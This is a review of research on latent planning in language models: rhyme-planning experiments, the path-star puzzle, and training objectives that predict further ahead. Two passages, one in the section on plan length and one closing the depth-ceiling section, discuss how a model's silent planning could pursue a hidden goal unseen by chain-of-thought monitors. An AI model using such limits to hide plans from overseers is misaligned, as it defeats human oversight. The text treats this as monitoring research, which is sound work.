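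Jim Maar and colleagues tested many more models in *What's the plan?* They used 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and a simpler intervention called steering. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", and did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick". The difference between the averages gives a direction from one sound to the other:

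$$s = 1.5 \times (\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

Adding $s$ to the activations of a single token at the end of the first line should make the model end the next line with the "-ain" sound. This worked in every model, and most models produced the steered rhymes about as often as their normal ones.

One opening line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 completed it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After steering, it tended to end with "sun and rain" instead. Maar and colleagues then tested whether the middle of a line had prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the gap. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't specify a rhyme sound. If the model still picks the right sound more often than chance, the earlier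 words must have been leading toward it. All the models passed this test, including those with a billion parameters, although the smaller ones generally scored lower. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford looked for the point in the text where the planned rhyme takes effect. They trained probes to read the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. The probes worked well on the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and the signal at the line break was more distinct in larger models. They then ran each model on two versions of a prompt, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the model now rhymed with "fear".

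The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers copied that token's activations at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the fourteen models tested, only the largest Gemma used the rhyme information at the line break. Probes could also read the rhyme there in the large Qwen and Llama models, but changing that information had almost no effect, which shows that a probe can detect information the model does not use.

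In the largest Gemma, copying the activations at the last word worked in the early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30, when copying at the line break began to work. The rhyme information had moved from the last word to the line break. Five of the model's attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a steering experiment with more data found the same difference between the three largest models.

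### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues found planning in every model they tested. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in couplets, and *Where's the Plan?* found an active plan at the line break in one of fourteen models. The studies tested different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

They intervened at different tokens. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. The activations there mostly represent the word itself, so steering them is close to editing the prompt. Replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt would also change the model's rhyme, but that wouldn't be evidence of a plan. Success at the last word shows that the model uses the sound, but not when it decides how the second line will end. At the line break, where the model has read the rhyme word but not yet begun to write, Maar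 and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* reports the same result for Gemma 3 27B but did not test Gemma 2.

The tests of backward planning also differed in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even slight preparation in the remaining words could raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line. The steering already favored the right sound, so it could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between.

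A model can also pass Maar and colleagues' test by planning only the last few words. If it selects "light" just before writing "bathed in golden", those three words will help it recover the rhyme, even though it wrote the first half of the line without planning the ending. Their analysis of Gemma 2 9B fits this account. In the examples they examined, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect of steering. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected word choice only near its end.

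The studies also set different standards for choosing between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues asked questions that suggested an answer such as "eye" or "heart", and found that steering toward the other answer changed how often all 23 models wrote "an". Hanna and Ameisen required the model to choose correctly without help, which their smallest models never did when the correct article was "an". A small model may prepare for the noun slightly, but not enough to overcome its preference for "a".

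The results suggest that most models bring in the rhyme late and adjust the last few words to fit it. Few of the models tested so far hold a rhyme at the line break and use it from there. Size alone does not explain which ones do, because Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, did this and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, did not.

### Alternative endings and changes of plan

Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available before it began the second line, and it switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". A good planner keeps alternatives available like this until it has to choose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same behavior in other tasks, including an artificial grammar, pathfinding and ordinary text.

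They compressed blocks of a model's activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much the code for one block reveals about the code for another. This quantity is called mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If each block has two equally common codes, the mutual information is one bit when the code before the answer always determines the code for the later text, and zero when the earlier code is unrelated to the later one.

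Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the activations before the output contained information about tokens beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. The models also retained information about correct continuations that they did not go on to write, and the amount varied with task difficulty and model quality.

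This method avoids training a probe to recognize a particular answer, but it still measures association rather than cause. The researchers use it only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence that a model can use an alternative it has kept.

A plan may also seem short because the model replaces it. In Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, the researchers proposed that a prompt written by a person is slightly unlike the text a model represents best, so the model is uncertain how to respond. In their account, the probability of planning a response $s$ after a prompt $I$ on a given kind of task $\phi$ is

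$$P(s \mid I, \phi) \propto P(I \mid s, \phi)\, P(s \mid \phi)$$

The model's plan depends on its general expectations for tasks of this kind and on how well the response fits this particular prompt. When the prompt is unclear to the model, the general expectations dominate. As the model writes, the fit to the prompt counts for more and the plan changes. A researcher who reads the first plan would then predict the later text badly, even though the model had been planning all along.

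Yan and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to list guesses of people's heights, then tried to predict later guesses from earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or three guesses, they improved over the course of the list. By the end, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

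These results are weak evidence of planning. The models always chose the most probable token, and lists produced this way can settle into a pattern, which makes later numbers easy to predict without any plan. The researchers also had only 69 examples for each position in the list and thousands of activation values to fit them with, which makes a good fit easier to get. They did not change the activations to see whether the guesses changed.

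In their other experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued from 64 of its own numbers instead, its first number averaged 9.4. The theory predicts this improvement, but the overall pattern is less clear. Across seven averages, Llama's first number changed significantly in five cases, and in two of those it moved further from the true average. Qwen showed no significant change in any. The theory may explain short horizons, but these experiments do not yet establish it.

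### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a clearer case of look-ahead than number lists. *Where's the Plan?* cites a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues as mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing neural network had learned to look ahead. Yan and colleagues describe the pattern as "plan-first", meaning that information about the future is present in the early and middle layers, before the network determines its immediate output.

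Chess is easier to interpret because a good move depends on what can follow it. Sacrificing a knight to win the queen two moves later makes sense only because of the later move. A couplet rarely forces a choice like this, since "His hunger was" can lead to many different rhymes. However, a chess network needs to represent only a board with fixed rules. Its success shows that a network can learn to look ahead without writing anything down, but not that a language model does so when it writes prose.

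### How far ahead the plans reach

The longest plan found in a language model with these interventions covers one line of verse. In the couplets used in *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, the study's probes did no better at that distance than guesses based on word frequency. The plans in Qwen-3 mostly extended to the next word or a short phrase.

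All of these models are weaker than those that now solve long formal planning problems. The stronger models can do much of their planning in their chains of thought, so they do not need to hold a long plan in their activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model with strong latent planning could work toward a hidden goal without alerting anyone who monitors its output, though they found little complex planning in Qwen-3.

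Hanna and Ameisen suggest that latent plans are short partly because pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan. If a model fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the noun. The mistake slightly increases the loss on one token, and the model never has to continue from the wrong article. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output does have to continue from its mistakes, so they expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan.

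## A small graph puzzle that next-token training fails to solve

On some tasks, next-token training keeps a model from learning to plan, which is a bigger problem than the weak pressure to plan that Hanna and Ameisen describe. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a puzzle where this happens because the model sees the correct earlier text during training. A person can solve the puzzle in seconds with a pencil, but the models they trained in the usual way did no better than guessing.

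### One hard step

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several arms leave a center and never branch or meet. Take a center numbered 7 with three arms. One runs through 12 and 45 to 3, another through 30 and 8 to 61, and the last through 22 and 19 to 54. The model receives the connections in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path:

```
connections: 19-54, 7-30, 45-3, 8-61, 7-12, 22-19, 7-22, 30-8, 12-45
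start: 7    goal: 61
answer: 7 30 8 61
```

The easy way to solve it is to work backward from 61. The only connection to 61 comes from 8, and the only connection to 8 comes from 30. Since 30 is next to the center, it is the first step. The rest of the path is easy to follow, because each node on an arm has only one connection leading outward. The numbers change with every puzzle, so the model has to learn a procedure rather than memorize answers.

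All three first steps from the center look equally good, and the right one depends on a node at the far end of an arm, so the solver has to work out the end of the answer before writing its beginning.

### How copying removes the signal

In teacher forcing, the model predicts each step with the true earlier steps in view. If $G$ stands for the connections, start and goal, training on this puzzle tries to raise the sum

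$$\log p(30 \mid G, 7) + \log p(8 \mid G, 7\ 30) + \log p(61 \mid G, 7\ 30\ 8)$$

The model can predict 8 by finding the connection that starts at 30 and copying its other end, and it can predict 61 from 8 in the same way. Neither step requires the goal, and networks learn this kind of lookup quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

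Copying fails at the first step because three connections start at 7. A model that guesses there and copies the rest gives the whole answer a probability of one in three. Its perplexity over the three steps is about 1.44, where 1 is perfect, so it looks like a good predictor even though it can't solve the puzzle.

The second term of the sum could have trained the model to find part of the backward route if the model had needed to find 8 by starting from 61. Wu and colleagues showed that errors at later positions can train a network to prepare for those positions earlier, but here the later errors disappear once the model can copy 8.

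That leaves only the first step to learn from, and a partly correct procedure predicts it no better than a guess, because one wrong backward lookup leads the model to an arbitrary node. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with $C$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, a learner may have to search through about $C^l$ combinations. Ten candidates and four steps give 10,000. They acknowledge that a learner inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try, since the correct procedure uses the same lookup at every step. The calculation explains why the first step could be hard to learn, but experiments are needed to establish that it is.

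### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a type of network that does not use attention. They trained each model on 200,000 puzzles of one shape, then tested it on new puzzles of the same shape. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, where an answer counts as correct only if the whole path is right.

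| Arms | Nodes per arm | Chance | Ordinary training | Without the true prefix | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, all three models scored at chance or below. To check that the models had learned to copy, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first step and let them continue. On every shape except the one with 20 arms, the models followed the chosen arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

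Copying might also have interfered with learning the first step. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to name only the first node, which left nothing to copy. It still scored 50.2% with two short arms and 10.4% with ten. So the first step is hard to learn by itself, and copying does harm by leaving the model nothing else to learn from.

Training without the true prefix restores the missing signal. The researchers replaced the earlier steps in the input with identical dummy symbols and trained the model to give the same answer. The model then had to find node 8 from the connections and the goal. The node just before the goal can be found with one lookup, and the model can then look up the node before that. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first and eventually solved four of the six graph shapes tested almost perfectly.

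It scored zero on the other two. The small transformer solved only the simplest shape this way, and Mamba solved none. Without a shortcut, the models usually could not even fit the training puzzles. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls the method inconsistent but still cites its successes as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. That seems fair, since the same network solved the same puzzles once the true prefix was removed. Researchers have since proposed other objectives that make a model look further ahead, including one by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues in *Thinking into the Future*.

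Reversing the answer worked better still. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write "61 8 30 7", it solved nearly every puzzle, even with ordinary teacher forcing. In this order, each step takes a single lookup, and the text contains the backward search. A reasoning model can get the same benefit by writing the path backward in its chain of thought and then giving the answer in forward order.

Addition has a similar structure, because the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from the right. In a test with three-digit numbers, a small transformer needed the fewest examples when it wrote the sum last digit first, and the most when it wrote the sum in the usual order. Training without the true prefix fell in between.

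Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent. An author has to decide that the friend is a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model in training reads the betrayal first and can use it to help predict the explanation, so it may never learn that the author thought of the explanation first. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them.

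They did not test this and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. A novel, unlike the center of a path-star graph, usually gives many hints about where it is going. Language models also learn to prepare for some rhymes, so copying does not always remove the training signal for planning.

### Learning the wrong thing and making slips

This failure differs from the one in LeCun's compounding-error argument, under which long answers should fail more often than short ones. On the puzzles with two arms, GPT-2 Large scored 48.9% when the arms had four nodes and 49.2% when they had 19. The model makes its error at the first step, so a longer arm does not lower its score.

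Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested the small transformer after giving it the correct first node. It nearly always finished the path, even on arms with 39 nodes. So the model could follow a long path accurately but had not learned which one to take.

The two problems need different remedies. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) argues that teacher forcing never teaches a model to handle errors that compound as it writes, whereas reinforcement learning does. But if the model has to answer the star puzzle immediately, a reward for the correct path indicates only whether the first node was right, and that signal had already proved too weak.

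Bachmann and Nagarajan write that checking and backtracking when the model is used cannot repair the failure either. In one sense they can, because a program that rejected paths with the wrong ending would soon find the right arm. But the program would then be doing the search, and trying every path works only because the puzzle contains a single choice. With ten choices in a row, five options at each and a check only at the end, a guessing model would succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts.

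### Paths the model never saw joined

In the star puzzle, the model gets a new map each time. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead examined what a transformer learns about one fixed map from example routes. Each training text named a start and a destination, then listed the nodes on a valid path between them. The model then had to write paths for new pairs.

A simple method solves the task. At each node, it moves to a node that the current one connects to and that can reach the destination. This requires a table of direct connections (adjacency) and a table of which nodes can eventually reach which others (reachability). Wang and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can store both tables in its weights.

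They then analyzed what training puts there. In a simplified transformer, the probability of moving from node $i$ to node $k$ on the way to destination $t$ is

$$p(k \mid i, t) \propto \exp(M_{ik} + V_{tk})$$

where $M$ should come to hold the connections and $V$ the reachability. Training learns a high value of $M_{ik}$ if some path went from $i$ to $k$, and a high value of $V_{tk}$ if some path to $t$ passed through $k$. If paths to $t$ occur in the training data but none passes through $k$, training keeps lowering $V_{tk}$, even if $k$ does in fact lead to $t$.

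Suppose the training paths include A–B–C and C–D–E, and A also connects to a dead end, X. To get from A to E, the model should start with B. But no training path to E passed through B, so training hasn't made the model more likely to choose B than X. It may even jump to D, which it associates with E, although A and D aren't directly connected.

Full transformers with up to six layers had the same weakness. On graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, they were accurate when the network was large enough for the graph and the training paths had covered the relevant part of the route. In most cases they did much worse when they had to join several segments that had never appeared together in training. In the one-layer models, the weights for routes that existed but never appeared in training were almost the same as those for impossible routes. Wang and colleagues report consistent results on Blocksworld,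 where each node of the graph is an arrangement of blocks.

These models had to write the path immediately, without first writing out any reasoning. A person who has learned two bus routes separately also has to think to notice that they share a stop. The study shows that next-token training does not join separately learned paths in the network's weights, but a model that can write out its reasoning might still join them when needed. Wang and colleagues suggest that more varied training paths would also help. In the star puzzle, by contrast, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited examples might not help, because the model could fit them all by copying.

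### What a perfect predictor would do

Some theorists draw nearly the opposite conclusion about next-token prediction. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves a one-to-one correspondence between language models and energy-based models. Energy-based models score a whole text at once, so they can take the ending into account when evaluating the beginning.

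The proof starts from the product rule for the probability of a text. The correspondence is a special case of an equation from reinforcement learning, the soft Bellman equation, which for text takes the form

$$q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \log \sum_{a'} \exp q(s', a')$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, $s'$ is the text with that token added, and $r$ is the part of the whole-text score that the token contributes. The last term adds up the value of everything that could follow. The score $q$, which determines the probability of the next token, therefore includes the value of the text that could come after that token.

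In the star puzzle, suppose the whole-text score is nonzero only for the correct path. Of the three possible first steps, only 30 has a continuation that ends at 61, so the sum over continuations is zero for the other two. A next-token predictor that matches this score exactly must choose 30. It doesn't need a separate planner, because computing the exact probability of the first step already requires taking the ending into account.

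Yan and colleagues take this to mean that training a model to predict the next token in effect trains it to plan whole sequences. That would follow if training always found the exact predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that such a predictor exists for their puzzle but object that training may not find it. Once a model has learned to copy and guess, its loss is only that of a single coin toss or die roll. To reduce it further, the model must learn a complete backward search, and nothing in its training has helped it build one.

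The two results are therefore compatible. The next-token objective rewards planning whenever planning improves prediction, and its best possible solution to the star puzzle plans perfectly. Whether a real network finds that solution depends on whether it can learn the plan in small steps that each reduce the loss. In *ALPINE*, the examples may also contain too little information for the network to learn which unseen routes exist.

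### How deep a plan models learn without writing

The models of 2024 were small, so larger ones might find the backward search themselves. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this on the same star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling*. The model had to name only the first node, without writing anything beforehand. They varied the number of arms from two to ten and defined a puzzle's depth as the number of nodes on each arm, so the example with 7 at the center has a depth of three. They left out depth two, where one lookup from the goal gives the answer.

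Each model trained on puzzles of a single depth, so it could not learn easy ones first and build on them. The researchers corrected for guessing with a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of arms. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. A model passed a depth if it did clearly better than chance for at least one number of arms, with a probability below one in 100,000 that luck explained the result.

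| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The smallest transformer learned to perfectly solve puzzles like the one with 7 at the center. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, but the shortest arms in the earlier study had four nodes. With arms that long, the new transformer failed too, even with up to 32 layers.

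The model usually first learned to name some neighbor of the center, which gave it chance accuracy. Then it either jumped abruptly to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at chance and memorized its training puzzles. One would expect this pattern if a partly correct procedure earns no credit.

Larger models handled graphs with many arms much better, but could solve only slightly deeper ones. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune, did best. With its hidden reasoning turned off, it reached depth five without examples and depth seven with them.

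The limits are less exact than they look in the table. At depth five, GPT-4o solved puzzles with two, three, five and ten arms almost perfectly but scored at chance with four. Qwen 3 32B solved those with four and five arms and failed on those with two, three and ten. More arms should not make a puzzle easier, so whether a model learns the procedure probably depends partly on luck. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that more data would improve its results.

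Finding the procedure is harder for the models than carrying it out. Models trained only at depth five did better than chance at depths up to eight, but models trained at depth six, seven or eight never beat chance. On graphs that were too deep for them, the models often picked a node on the correct arm other than the first one. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. It had learned to work backward from the goal but could not take enough steps.

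The difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward path. These models solved puzzles of depth 20, the greatest depth tried, after only 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps during training, and the small transformer learned to solve puzzles of depth six without writing any steps, at least when the puzzles had two arms.

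Training on a mix of shallow and deep puzzles also helps. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained this way learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. So the limit of three to five steps applies when a model has to discover a procedure from final answers at one difficult depth, and is not a limit on what the networks can compute. Ordinary text contains problems of varying difficulty, so pretraining may favor latent planning more than this test does.

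These results matter to people who read a model's chain of thought to check for deception or harmful plans. Anyone can read a written plan, provided the model writes what it is actually doing, but a latent plan can be found only with methods like those used on Haiku, which work on only some prompts. If models cannot work out long plans silently, they have to write down much of the reasoning behind a complicated scheme, where an overseer can see it. Xu and colleagues conclude that their results support such monitoring, and they cite work suggesting that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This support is limited, because a harmful plan may need only a few steps, and training that starts with easy problems or gradually removes the written steps can produce deeper latent plans. The deepest plan in the table also belongs to the newest model, so overseers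 would need to repeat the test on each new generation.

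## Training a model to predict further ahead

Reversing the answers made the path-star puzzle easy, but it requires someone to know in advance which order is easy, and nobody knows that for ordinary text. Several groups have therefore looked for a more general way to train models on unlabeled text. They leave the text unchanged and change what the model has to predict from it.

### Several tokens at once

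Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next $n$ tokens at every position instead of only the next one. A shared trunk, which makes up most of the network, reads the text so far. On top of it sit $n$ separate output heads, one for each upcoming token. The loss adds up their errors:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t)$$

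With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss. An earlier model for tasks such as summarization, *ProphetNet* (2020), also learned to predict several upcoming tokens at each step. To make the comparison with ordinary training fairer, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added, so that both models had the same number of parameters.

After "Someone who handles financial records is", one head must predict "an" and the next must predict "accountant" before the model has seen "an". The new loss therefore directly rewards a model for representing the noun early, which next-token training does only weakly.

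The researchers also argue that the loss gives more weight to choices that determine what follows. Suppose a travel plan could continue with "train" or "ferry", and the next few words are hard to predict until that choice is known. With three heads, six predictions made from the three positions before the choice depend on getting it right: three of the word itself and three of the words after it. A routine word accounts for only three. With $n$ heads, a choice point gets a weight of $n(n+1)/2$ and a routine token a weight of $n$. With four heads, these weights are 10 and 4.

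The same argument can be put in terms of mutual information. If $X$ is the next token and $Y$ the one after it, the uncertainty that a two-token model has to reduce is

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

Gloeckle and colleagues set the last term aside because it comes up again at the next position. The remaining terms give the information that $X$ shares with $Y$ twice the weight it has in ordinary training. This explains why the loss should favor tokens that matter for what follows, but the extra weight is useful only if the earlier text contains some clue to those tokens. If the earlier text gives no clue whether the writer took the train or the ferry, the model gets a larger penalty for something it could not have known.

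### Coding gains and their limits

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on computer code and tested them on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved in one attempt.

| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
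| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The largest model solved 17% more problems on MBPP, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, and 12% more on HumanEval. The two smallest models got worse, which the researchers think is why earlier work mostly overlooked the method.

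Predicting further ahead helped only up to a point. In a 7-billion-parameter model, MBPP scores rose from 30.0% when the model predicted one token at a time to 33.8% with four, then fell to 30.7% with eight. On a harder set of problems, six worked best. The gain was much larger when the model read code byte by byte, and predicting eight bytes at a time raised the score from 19.3% to 32.3%. But eight bytes of this code are only about three tokens, so the most useful distance was again a few tokens, which is very short for a plan.

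Outside coding, the results were mixed. On multiple-choice tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly. Summaries improved a little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model did better than the ordinary one after training on 200 billion tokens and worse after 500 billion.

The method also makes generation faster. The extra heads draft the next few tokens, and the model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match what its ordinary head would have produced. On code, the 7-billion-parameter model kept about 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens, which made generation three times as fast. Drafting doesn't change the final text, so the speedup is not evidence that the model plans better.

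### Predicting from both ends

Separate prediction heads can each give the right probabilities for their own token without capturing how the tokens depend on each other. Suppose one text always continues with either "heads heads" or "tails tails", and another with either "heads tails" or "tails heads", with both options equally likely in each text. In both cases, each prediction head should give each word a 50% chance, so the model can represent the two texts identically without increasing its loss at that point.

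Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, proposed an objective that rules this out. One network, $F$, reads the text from the beginning up to some point, and another, $B$, reads it backward from the end to a later point. Using only these two summaries, the model has to predict the token just after the opening and the token just before the ending:

$$-\log P(x_{t+1} \mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})) - \log P(x_{t+k-1} \mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T}))$$

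Hu and colleagues prove that if the model makes both predictions perfectly, $F$ must contain everything in the opening that is relevant to the rest of the text. They call such a summary a belief state. In the proof, the model produces the continuation backward, with $F$ as its only information about the opening. It predicts the last token from $F$, then uses $F$ and that token to predict the one before it, and so on until the continuation is complete.

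In the earlier star puzzle example, the path was 7, 30, 8, 61. If the opening stops at 7 and the ending is 61, the model has to predict 8. It can't look back at the list of connections at that point, so $F$ must already include the fact that 8 leads to 61. If the ending is "8 61", it has to predict 30. Each prediction takes one lookup, as it did when the researchers reversed the answers. After training, a fixed placeholder for an empty ending replaces the backward network, and the model writes the path from the beginning.

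The Belief State Transformer solved every type of star graph that Hu and colleagues tried, including one with two arms of 19 nodes. A model trained to predict the whole path at once solved only the simplest type. When the researchers removed either the backward network or the prediction of the previous token from the Belief State Transformer, its accuracy fell to chance. It also learned the end of the path first and the beginning last, as one would expect if it works backward from the goal.

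These puzzles had only 50 possible node numbers, and the model trained on new puzzles throughout. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test under Bachmann and Nagarajan's conditions, with 100 node numbers and a fixed set of 200,000 examples. The Belief State Transformer still solved two of the three graph types but began to fail on the third, which had seven arms of six nodes each.

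The computation required is a bigger obstacle. A text of 1,000 tokens has roughly half a million pairs of openings and endings. On simple children's stories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary model and was worse at predicting the next token. A revised version, which uses 2% of the pairs and puts most of the weight on next-token prediction, matched the ordinary model but was still almost four times slower. Hu and colleagues obtained their star-graph results with the original version.

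The researchers also used the model to fill in the middle of stories. It generated several candidate middles, branching where its next-word prediction was least certain, and the one that best fitted the given ending was kept. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose this version over a standard fill-in-the-middle model's 64% of the time, with a 95% interval of 54% to 74%. This method searches over alternatives to reach a goal, but the search runs in the software around the network. The stories got worse when the researchers replaced this search with ordinary beam search, so the gain does not come from the training objective alone.

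### Predicting a summary of the future

The exact token 50 positions ahead is usually impossible to predict, and a separate head for each future position would take a lot of compute. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds just one extra head to the model, which predicts a summary of the upcoming text. The simpler kind of summary is a bag of words, which lists the tokens that will appear in a long stretch of that text, without their order.

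On star graphs with two arms, this was enough for perfect accuracy at both path lengths tested, six and eight. Ordinary training failed at both lengths, as did predicting one extra token. A model with four extra heads still failed on the longer path. For the path 7, 30, 8, 61, the bag at the center contains 8 and 61. The model can get 61 from the question and 8 with a single lookup, so training rewards it for each part of the backward route it learns, which ordinary training does not do.

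A bag of words also includes many words irrelevant to the current choice. Mahajan and colleagues demonstrated this with texts made of unrelated groups, each listing several children followed by their parent. Knowing a group's parent in advance helps to predict its next child, but knowing the members of other groups doesn't. The bag of words sped up learning only when a text had no more than about six groups.

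The paper's main proposal is to learn the summary instead. A second language model, trained to read text from right to left, predicts each token from everything after it. Its internal state at that point should contain mainly the parts of the later text that bear on the current token. The main model's extra head learns to predict that state from the text so far. In the test with children and parents, this sped up learning for every number of groups. The drawback is having to train a second model with the same architecture.

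Mahajan and colleagues then pretrained ordinary language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the larger on a trillion tokens. They report gains of up to 5% on mathematics and coding over both next-token and multi-token training. But the multi-token models had only one extra head, while Gloeckle and colleagues found that predicting four tokens at a time worked best for code. The comparison is fair in terms of the number of heads, but it may understate how well multi-token prediction can perform.

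### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues' own method, next-latent prediction, does not use a second language model. Let $h_t$ be the model's final internal state after reading $t$ tokens. During training, a small additional network receives $h_t$ and the next token, and has to predict $h_{t+1}$. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_h L_h + \lambda_{KL} L_{KL}$$

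where $L_h$ measures how far the predicted state is from the real one, $L_{KL}$ measures how much the two states differ in the next-token probabilities they produce, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each part.

A transformer normally has little need to keep a complete summary of the earlier text in $h_t$, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens. The small network can't look them up, so it can predict $h_{t+1}$ only if $h_t$ already contains whatever the next state will draw from the earlier text. Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a belief state if the model predicts both the next token and the next state perfectly, even if it predicts only one step ahead. The small network is then a world model in the narrow sense that it predicts how a token changes the model's representation of the text.

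This model solved nearly all the star puzzles, including those where the Belief State Transformer began to fail. For these tests, the researchers set the prediction distance to reach from the center of the star to the goal. Nobody could choose such a distance in advance for ordinary text.

They also used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, the player can multiply 90 by 8 to get 720, subtract 20 from 50 to get 30, and divide 720 by 30. The first step moves far from the target and makes sense only because of the last one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

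| Training | One step beyond the usual prediction | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2 | 57.3 |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.8 | 58.7 |

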